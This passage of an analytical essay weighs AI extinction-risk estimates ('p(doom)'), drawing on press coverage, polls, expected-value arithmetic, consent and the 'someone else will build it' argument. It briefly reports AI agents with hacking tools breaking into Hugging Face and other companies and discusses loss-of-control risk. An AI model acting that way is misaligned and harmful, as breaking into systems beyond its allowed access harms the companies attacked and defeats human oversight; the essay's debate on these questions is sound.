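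The numbers changed as people repeated them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but, a few lines later, described a greater than 10% chance that AI would destroy us by 2030. Five days later, The Irish Times (2026) ran the headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*. Both apparently combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. If the danger is the same each year, that mistake more than doubles the risk implied by Hubinger's estimate.

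### Alarm, gaffe, marketing or threat

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But it suggested that people outside the labs were increasingly hearing such warnings as safety alarms. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. AI researchers may use 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but passengers who heard that number from Boeing would get off the plane.

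Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the marketing theory: that a product able to kill everyone must be good at office work, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism, and that the labs want rules only they can satisfy. He replies that unaffiliated experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. He also points out that the heads of the labs gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Big Technology adds that politicians were using the warnings to call for pauses, which could hurt the companies' revenue and listings.

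These replies work well against the idea that the whole worry is invented, but less well against the weaker suspicion that a company may welcome some sincere warnings and tolerate them as long as they make its products look powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long criticised p(doom), argue in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the warnings may be sincere but wrong, a possibility they complain almost everyone overlooked.

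The angriest response came from the computer scientist Cal Newport. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that employees of an American company were saying they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, one they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident, and had then "declared that they have no interest in stopping". "All of this should make you angry," he told his readers. He wanted the labs to stop amplifying systems in which AI agents with hacking tools run for days without supervision, and thought this would cost them almost none of their projected revenue.

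### The number, or the number joined to building

Most of the readings criticize the post as frightening, insincere or tactless. Newport instead seems angry that the speakers believe the forecast and build AI anyway. The number itself probably isn't what upset him, because he thinks it is mistaken. He writes that agents powered by language models can't become superintelligent on their own.

The declaration Newport attributes to them isn't in either post he quotes. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best and had no plan. Newport seems to have inferred from the company's conduct that its staff had accepted the danger, and then treated the inference as something they had said. The trolley experiments left open whether listeners would do the same with a lab leader who only states a risk. Newport is one listener who does, but one angry blog post doesn't show how common the inference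 is.

Earlier estimates also suggest that the figure alone didn't cause the reaction to Hubinger's post. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had both named odds of up to 20%, and Amodei had said 25% the year before. None of these estimates caused a similar reaction, even though Amodei runs an AI lab. Hubinger also admitted in his post that there was no plan, which Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* presented as more alarming than the prediction, and he endorsed a colleague who had just quit in protest.

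Other things had also changed by that September. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people were still uneasy about it. Harford wonders whether the timing was to blame, or Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". Coxon's post also passed 110 million views within days, so many people may have been seeing a probability of extinction for the first time.

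Those who objected to the number itself mostly sounded scornful rather than angry. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares assigning odds to a late-night session in a college dormitory, and imagines somebody choosing 27% "just to be cheeky". People may have been angry because companies kept building AI, and merely disbelieving about the number. To test this, researchers could show randomly chosen readers the same sentence from a professor, from a lab employee, and from a lab employee whose company had stopped.

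The Next Web was kinder to Hubinger and his colleagues, calling their situation "not hypocrisy but a trap" because each lab thinks that if it stopped, the lead would go to whoever worries least. That excuse depends on the replaceability argument.

### Whether the figures mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor published their case against p(doom) estimates in 2024 and reposted it in autumn 2026 with a new preface, in which they said the estimates were no more rigorous than before. They say in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic of a probability.

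One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. This requires a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the one in question. For one driver's risk of an accident, the class could be other drivers in the same city. For AI extinction, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

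Another way to get a probability is to deduce it from a reliable model. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he knows the thief is working through six busts of Napoleon, one of which hides a jewel. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids partly in this way, because asteroids move according to known physical laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave.

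That leaves subjective estimates, such as Hubinger's. Narayanan and Kapoor think p(doom) figures make "vague intuitions and fears" look like measurements, though they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. People are used to probabilities that come from a tested method, so a percentage makes a guess seem sounder than it is. Hinton has called such estimates wild guesses. More recently, he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports.

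Hubinger's knowledge of AI only partly answers his critics. He knows a great deal about how models misbehave, which bears on whether people could control a much more capable one. It bears much less on whether such a system could kill eight billion people, which is partly a question about biology, weapons and how well societies recover. Talking Points Memo makes this complaint about AI insiders in general, saying most of them know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting.

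The usual reply to people who refuse to give a probability is that they still act on a belief about how likely the danger is. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and certainly prevent a disaster whose harm you value at $100 trillion. On an expected-value view, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is more than 0.01%. A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows the odds is acting as though they were below 0.01%, without having to defend that figure.

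This reply is strong against officials who treat "we can't know" as if it meant "it won't happen". It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who object on grounds of political legitimacy. They think governments must be able to justify burdensome rules to the people affected, and that a stranger's hunch isn't a justification. They don't mind companies and private people using such forecasts for their own decisions. By that standard, Coxon could properly quit over a private estimate, but a senator shouldn't write a law that depends on Hubinger's.

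A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, caught them making something like the mistake they criticise. The original essay claimed that restrictions based on these forecasts were likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. The reader asked how the essay could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader was happy with policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, but thought that the uncertainty also applied to claims about the effects of restrictions.

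Numbers also make it easier to hold people to what they said. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let us see who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, but forecasts of smaller events leading up to it can. The forecasting project involving Tetlock also covers disasters that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, which are common enough to score.

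Verbal estimates of risk are harder to check than percentages. On the same Wednesday that Hubinger posted, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He might have meant 2% or 40%. Giving no number kept newspapers from misquoting one, but readers could not tell how likely he thought the catastrophe was. A percentage is a better report of what a speaker believes, provided that listeners know it is only a belief.

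### What arguments do to people's estimates

The one relevant test found no sign that the public becomes more worried on hearing that experts give 5% or 10%. AI Impacts asked Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous, and asked again. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates, which suggests that percentages carry less unearned authority than critics fear.

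A commenter on the results offered the explanation that participants may have moved towards the experts' estimate. That argument gave the estimate as about 5%, and participants had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so for many of them this meant moving down. If so, they treated the number as authoritative, and it reassured them.

The study's results should be treated as rough, because its organisers called it small and "scrappy" and did no careful error checking. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading the argument, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One argument was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out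 of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The format also affected the answers. People who chose from buttons with ranges gave lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem normal. In an early round with counterarguments printed under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. A publicly stated p(doom) evidently changes easily, and some apparent persuasion is noise.

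Longer material seems to move people more. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes surveys in which 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50, saw a news article or video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles. But the Observatory campaigns on the issue, and the surveys had no comparison group that read something unrelated. Each person also answered twice in one sitting and may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The study didn't test whether the change lasted.

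*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports how the Harvard audience's answers changed during the March 2026 event. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone, then answered objections. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose by about six points. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

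Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to mean much. The participants had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study. The result shows that a talk can change a sympathetic audience's estimates on the night.

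All of these researchers asked how likely listeners thought the catastrophe was, but none reports whether listeners trusted the person who told them about it, which matters more to a speaker worried about the trust penalty. An audience might fully accept Hubinger's 10% and trust Anthropic less as a result.

### Whether admitting uncertainty loses trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that measured trust directly, using less frightening numbers than a probability of extinction. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Some participants read only a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, while others also read how uncertain it was. The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only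 slightly less, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that stating error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm, but that disagreement among experts tended to have bad effects. Dries and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, found that communicators who had stated the uncertainty at the outset lost less trust when the evidence later changed.

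A speaker who says "somewhere between 2% and 30%, and I'm mostly guessing" probably loses little compared with one who says "10%", and may be better off if they have to change their mind in a few years. The research on expert disagreement is less encouraging, because the press tends to publish p(doom) figures side by side, with one person at 1% and the next at 50%. The audience then sees specialists who can't agree, even when the specialists were answering different questions.

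I expect the small losses of trust in the van der Bles experiments to be a poor guide to how people react when a lab employee gives a figure like Hubinger's. The figures in those experiments were estimates of measured quantities, with an error range around them. Hubinger's figure isn't based on any measurement, and it concerns the listener's own death.

### The September polls

Pollsters surveyed Americans several times in the weeks after Coxon's post. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% had a lot. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models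 would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

The researchers' warnings may not fully explain the public's fear of AI or its loss of trust in the labs, because much of the fear was there already. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

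The pollsters asked about different things, so 53%, 63% and 73% don't show a rising trend. Someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance can be very concerned about it without thinking it at all likely. That person would be counted in Quinnipiac's 73% but not in YouGov's 53%.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question, which asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected more harm in March, up from the previous April. In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed". The question wasn't about human survival, so this doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, but it is evidence against the view that the episode turned the public against AI.

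Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for its question about trust in company leaders, so the 74% could be a rise, a fall or no change. Americans were already wary of the companies in the spring, when 76% told Quinnipiac that businesses weren't open enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Even a clear rise since March could have had several causes. Between the two polls, AI agents broke into real companies, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, and people kept worrying about jobs and data centres.

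The pollsters also didn't ask people why they distrusted the leaders, or whether they had seen Hubinger's post. Some respondents may distrust the labs because they believe him, and others because they think he was trying to attract business. Distrust could also have come first, since people already suspicious of AI companies would be more likely to see the warning as a sales pitch.

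## Defending a choice by its expected value

A surgeon who says that an operation kills one patient in ten is reporting a risk, and that figure alone can't support advice to have the operation. You would also want to know how ill you are, how much the operation would help, and whether a safer one exists. Likewise, people who disagree completely about what to do about AI can base their arguments on the same p(doom).

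Advocates of caution and some people who build AI both make expected-value arguments. Advocates of caution say that even a small chance of everyone dying outweighs whatever the world would gain by hurrying, while these builders say that the likely gains are worth the risk.

### How builders make the case

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, the company admits that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Near the end, the company says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

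The word "calculated" suggests arithmetic, but the passage gives no probability of winning the bet and no value for either outcome. Its argument depends on the claim that rivals would build the technology anyway.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated the chance that AI goes badly while his company has continued to build it. In 2023 he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, according to Fortune (2023). He used the figure as a reason for care, saying it was "incumbent on us" to prevent that outcome. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he says he hates, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%.

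Amodei didn't say that a 75% chance of AI going well justified a 25% chance of it going badly, but some listeners thought he did. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. His figure is also the wrong one for judging Anthropic's bet, because it is a forecast of how AI will turn out whoever builds it. The bet makes sense only if disaster is less likely with Anthropic building AI than without it.

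Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has made this argument openly. In 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20%, and Windows Central quotes him as adding, "I think that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario." In the two-by-two table of AI speakers, he belongs with the builders who include the risk in their case for going ahead.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a September 2026 interview that no gamble with humanity is acceptable (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that in the same interview he called a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable, and said that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not.

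He does weigh lesser harms against benefits. The following month he said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*. He was talking about hacks, misuse and scams, and he expected people to do far more good than harm with AI. Weighing scams against benefits is consistent with refusing to weigh extinction that way, since people can recover from a scam.

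The refusal is hard to apply, though. Altman also said that no lab had solved alignment. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind says the chance of a doomsday scenario is "not zero", according to Fortune (2026). If she is right, anyone who builds more capable AI takes some gamble with humanity. Altman must then think either that OpenAI's work adds nothing to the danger or that some level of risk below 10% is acceptable.

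### A gamble with invented numbers

Suppose that building a system brings a 90% chance of a gain worth 100 and a 10% chance of a loss of size L, and that not building it is worth 0. These numbers are only illustrative. The expected value of going ahead is:

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × L) = 90 − 0.1L

This is above zero only if L is below 900. Two people can therefore agree about the odds and the benefits and still disagree about building, because one thinks the loss is 500 and the other thinks it is 5,000. The limit falls quickly as the danger rises:

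| Chance of the loss | Going ahead beats not building only if the loss is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 20% | 400 |
| 25% | 300 |
| 50% | 100 |

By expected value, a 75% chance of a great gain justifies a 25% chance of a disaster only if the disaster is less than three times as bad as the gain is good. Amodei has never claimed that it is, but the odds don't justify going ahead without some such assumption.

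Musk's sentence has the same gap. If he meant that the good outcome is more probable, he left out L. In the invented gamble, the gain is nine times as likely as the loss, but going ahead is still a mistake if the loss is 1,000.

The sum also compares building with never building, whereas many advocates ask for a delay. Suppose that a delay for safety work would halve the chance of the loss to 5% and reduce the gain from 100 to 90, because some people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured. Waiting is then worth 85.5 − 0.05L, which is better than building now whenever L is above 90. If L is 500, the three choices come out as follows:

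- Build now: 90 − 50 = 40
- Wait, then build: 85.5 − 25 = 60.5
- Never build: 0

So a builder who shows that building now beats never building hasn't shown that it beats waiting. The advocate of waiting has to show that the delay would make AI safer. If the chance of the loss stayed at 10%, waiting would only shrink the gain.

### Whether anyone can fill in the numbers

Critics of p(doom) say nobody knows the probability, and some people inside the labs partly agree. Ibrahim said anything beyond "not zero" was "just me guessing". The guesses also vary widely. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

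A rough probability can be good enough, depending on the size of the loss. If you think the loss is 10,000 times as large as the gain, going ahead is wrong whether the chance of that loss is 1% or 25%. A builder would need more than a gut feeling to convince you that the chance was below about 0.01%, where going ahead becomes right. If you think the loss is only twice as large as the gain, going ahead is right at both 1% and 25%. A more precise estimate matters only when the rough one is close to the probability at which the answer changes.

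Some advocates don't do the calculation. When a reader asked the mathematician Olle Haggstrom where his double-digit estimates came from, he replied that the problem was too complicated for an exact calculation. He thought the situation as a whole pointed strongly towards extinction as the default outcome if anyone built superintelligence in the near future. Someone who believes that doesn't need to know L very precisely, but does have to defend the argument about superintelligence.

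The dispute is then about L, which is even harder to settle. Economists can price small risks by looking at how much extra pay people want for a dangerous job, but this doesn't work for certain death. Someone might take $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, which implies a value of $10 million for their life, but few people would agree to be killed for $10 million. After an extinction, there would also be nobody left to compensate.

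The answer then depends on whom you count, which no experiment on AI models can settle. If you count only the eight billion people alive now, and think AI could save many of them from early deaths, the loss may be only a few times the gain. If you also count everyone who would have been born in later centuries, the loss is vastly larger.

People's attitudes to their own deaths differ too. Axios reports that in July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, Musk said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would not be good, because he'd "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He is entitled to feel that way about his own life, but a parent of small children would probably choose a very different L.

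### Whether the sum settles the matter

Expected value is a good guide for an insurer with thousands of policies, because the good and bad results average out, but humanity can't average out its own extinction. Anthropic writes that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the arrival of powerful AI right but does need to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". If each new generation of AI carried its own 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving seven generations would be about 48%, even if each gamble had looked worthwhile at the time.

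A defender of the sum can answer that L should include all this, since a loss nobody can recover from is just a very large loss. That keeps the arithmetic consistent. But if you raise L until the sum gives the answer you already thought right, the sum is no longer your reason for that answer.

Others object that some acts are wrong whatever their expected value. Anthropic accepts something like this for its own model, since it doesn't want Claude to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. It also says that clear rules make most sense when errors would be severe or individual judgement may be unreliable. Both conditions seem to hold for a company that estimates the odds of a disaster while expecting to earn money from the technology. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't ask to be the only judge, and Amodei has proposed giving someone else the power to say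 no.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The examples involve different kinds of consent. A passenger can stay off the plane and a patient can refuse the drug. People who live near a reactor can't refuse it themselves, but a public authority has to license it on their behalf. Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe may never have used the product, and may live in a country whose government had no say. Jacob Coxon makes this complaint with the phrase "gambling with our lives".

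Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects more harshly. He calls building a product that endangers everyone in the world "an incredibly evil sort of thing to do by default". He thinks a company could begin to justify it only by raising the loudest possible alarm, among many other things. He complains that Amodei gave his 25% only because somebody asked him on a stage, and that outsiders have no idea what "really, really badly" means. This matters for consent as well as candor, because people can't accept or refuse a risk that nobody has clearly described to them.

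The usual reply is that every policy imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and a government that delays AI may leave some patients to die before a cure exists. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulating a technology can reduce its benefits directly as well as discourage innovation. A company that says only "we take safety seriously" and goes on building has accepted some chance of disaster, just as a company that puts the chance at 10% has, but it has made the trade-off harder for outsiders to criticise.

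The reply works against anyone who demands unanimous consent, since by that standard nobody could drive a car or pass a law. But it doesn't show that a company may decide for everyone else. Drivers follow traffic laws that voters can change, each trip adds very little danger, and an injured pedestrian can sue, whereas nobody could sue after an extinction. A company that expects to profit from the good outcome also has a motive to choose a low L.

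Amodei seems to accept much of this. He wants rules modelled on those for aircraft, under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, so a public authority would decide how much danger is too much. But this power applies to deployment, and some of the danger comes earlier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released, as Mint notes. Amodei adds that governments may need more aggressive measures if AI becomes a threat to humanity.

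### Small chances of losing everyone

Advocates who argue from expected value face an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. However unlikely you think he is to be telling the truth, he can promise a fortune large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. An advocate who multiplies a minute chance of extinction by trillions of future people can justify almost any sacrifice in the same way. An AI developer can use the same reasoning to argue that everyone should hurry, by multiplying a minute chance of a perfect future by the same trillions.

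Advocates reply that the probabilities in this debate aren't tiny, since Hubinger, Musk and Amodei have all given figures of 10% or more. At 10%, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, even without counting future people.

This is a good reply to lab leaders who have given such figures themselves. It is weaker against someone like LeCun, who never accepted them, and quoting more guesses won't help. An advocate also has to say how much the proposed measure would reduce the danger. A worldwide delay might cut a 10% risk to 5%, if the safety work succeeded. A single donation or a minor reporting rule might cut it by one chance in a billion. That still comes to eight expected lives when multiplied by eight billion people, but the argument again depends on a tiny probability that nobody can check. Advocates can avoid this by defending small measures on other grounds, such as what regulators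 would learn about the danger from a reporting rule.

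## Saying that someone else will build it anyway

A builder who defends AI by its expected value has to compare a world with the technology to one that delays it or goes without. Many people at frontier labs don't think either alternative is available, because they expect a rival to build the technology if they stop. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she had noticed a broad "techno-determinism" in the industry. She described employees who worry about what they are building but reason, "If I don't do it, they're going to do it."

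To justify building, this replaceability argument needs four claims:

1. If we don't build it, others will, on about the same schedule.
2. Our version will be safer than theirs.
3. Our taking part neither speeds up the race nor weakens anyone's efforts to restrain it.
4. What others would do excuses what we do.

The claims about the schedule, safety and the race are predictions, so evidence could count for or against them. The claim about excuses is a moral one, so you could accept every prediction and still reject the argument. Someone needs the claim about safety to argue that their work on AI helps, but not to argue only that it does little harm.

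### What the labs have claimed

Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that somebody was bound to find it, and he calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He expects that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democratic countries stopped, and he sees no way to persuade them otherwise. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning in February 2026, when it withdrew a pledge to pause.

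The word "nearly" matters, because a delay of a few months could help a lot if people used it for safety work. Amodei also thinks governments acting together can change the schedule. He wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, "spend" the resulting lead on building more carefully, and put their own companies under a common legal framework. So his claim is only that one company's withdrawal wouldn't change much.

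OpenAI described the same pressure some years earlier in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, which argues that even if every company would prefer to release only safe systems, many believe they can't because a rival might reach the market first. OpenAI presented this as a problem for companies to solve together, not as an excuse for its own conduct. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives the fuller argument, describing the labs as wanting to arrive first as the "responsible one".

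The founders of several labs have wanted theirs to be the responsible one. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told the magazine Persuasion that when Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed founding OpenAI in 2015, they wanted to be safer than DeepMind. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Musk, who had been talking about his terror of extinction since 2012, later started xAI.

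Each of these founders may have been sincere, and some may have been right about the lab they were trying to improve on. But each attempt to build AI more carefully added another competitor. Sun's worried Anthropic employee lists OpenAI and xAI among the rivals who would keep going, and both began as such attempts.

### Working out the net effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if our company stays out. If we take part, our safety research lowers it by one percentage point, but our competition makes everybody hurry, which raises it by two. The result is:

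10% − 1 + 2 = 11%

In this example the company has done real safety work and has still made the world more dangerous. If the added speed raised the risk by only half a point, the total would be 9.5% and taking part would help. So a lab that wants to show it is helping has to estimate both effects. The effect of speed is harder to estimate, because the lab can publish its safety research but no one can observe whether a rival would have started a training run six months later if the lab hadn't existed.

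There is some evidence that labs influence each other for the better. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Altman agreed to have independent safety auditors at OpenAI after Amodei called for them to monitor the labs. A defender of Anthropic could fairly say that a company outside the race wouldn't have had that effect. But if rivals copy a lab's safeguards, they probably also react to its new models, which makes it harder to claim that the lab doesn't speed them up.

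Taking part also gives a company influence over the rules. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, accuses Anthropic of quietly promoting a draft federal law that would make a dangerous training run very hard to stop. By his account of the leaked text, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and convince a federal court that the danger was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin is a critic, and the company could reply that a government might misuse an easier power. Amodei writes in his essay that rules should impose "the least burden necessary". Still, a company that is helping to write the law can't assume that its presence has no effect on restraint.

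### How several replaceable labs set the pace

A lab usually works out its own effect by treating its rivals' conduct as fixed. This goes wrong when the rivals do the same. Suppose that four labs are racing, and that the danger depends on how many of them race, again with invented numbers:

| Labs racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 0 | 1% |

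In this example, two or three competitors are already enough to make every lab hurry, so a fourth adds little risk. Each lab can truthfully say that if it alone dropped out, the risk would fall by only one point, from 11% to 10%. These four reductions add up to four points, but if all four labs stopped, the risk would fall by ten. The other six points come from the labs racing one another, and no lab counts them in its own estimate.

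The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a related puzzle in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). A hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bowl, each has clearly robbed somebody. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thought that small harms still count, and that a bandit couldn't escape blame by spreading his theft across many victims.

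Labs differ from the bandits because each lab also gives the others a reason to continue. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to the other company. The claim that the other labs won't stop is true partly because each lab expects the others to continue.

None of this proves that any one lab should quit. In the example, the chief executive of one company can remove only one point of risk, so it would be unfair to blame them for all ten. But "our leaving would change little" can be true even if the labs together cause almost all of the danger.

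### Whether other people's conduct is an excuse

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined a case in which such predictions are correct. George, a young chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

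Someone who judges only by results has to tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also requires him to treat the convictions his life is built around as one more item to weigh.

George's position resembles that of someone offered a job at a frontier lab more than that of the lab's chief executive. The job exists whether or not he takes it, whereas people who found a lab create a new competitor. George would also do good by being less productive than the zealot. A frontier lab can hardly do good by working more slowly than its rivals, because if it falls behind it loses the influence that was supposed to justify taking part.

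The excuse is strongest when the harm would happen just as soon without you and your involvement reduces it. In that case, refusing mostly protects your own conscience while other people suffer greater harm. Someone who thinks a lab is in this position can reasonably reject Williams's objection, but without evidence about the schedule and the race between labs, they are only hoping that it is.

Politicians and business people have used the argument in cases that are easier to judge. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would happily take over the trade with fewer scruples. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid losses at the energy company Enron, later said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and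 Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives both examples and reports tests of how the argument affects behaviour.

### What people do when they have the excuse

Falk and colleagues offered 252 people, mostly students, money to let a mouse die. Participants first watched a video of gas killing mice. Then 124 of them decided alone. Each could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of the group had chosen. Each had the same choice, but if anyone took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

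If only one person in a group took the money, that person would have killed eight mice, compared with one for a person deciding alone. Even so, significantly more people took the money in groups than alone, and every mouse in the group condition died. People were also more likely to take the money if they thought someone else in their group would.

They were probably right that someone else in the group would agree to kill the mouse. In an earlier study, 46% of people outside a market setting were willing to do so, according to *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016), a summary by the university research network HCEO. If each of eight people refused 54% of the time, all eight would refuse in fewer than one group in a hundred. The prediction behind the excuse was probably accurate, but the excuse still led more people to do what they would have refused to do alone.

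The researchers asked about these beliefs just after people had chosen, so some participants may have adopted a convenient belief to feel better. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Participants could keep €10 or send €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and groups were again more selfish than individuals. The researchers also asked uninvolved people to predict the results from the instructions, and their predictions closely matched the participants' beliefs.

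In the charity experiment, people in groups became still more selfish when they played a second time, while those who decided alone didn't. In another version, people chose in turn, and almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it. If lab leaders behave similarly, they could be more likely to abandon restraint when they know that one rival is racing than when they only suspect that some rival might be.

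The researchers told participants afterwards that the mice were surplus and that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed them all. The experiment therefore saved some mice. This defence of the study has much the same form as the argument the study was about, but the researchers could be nearly certain what would have happened without them.

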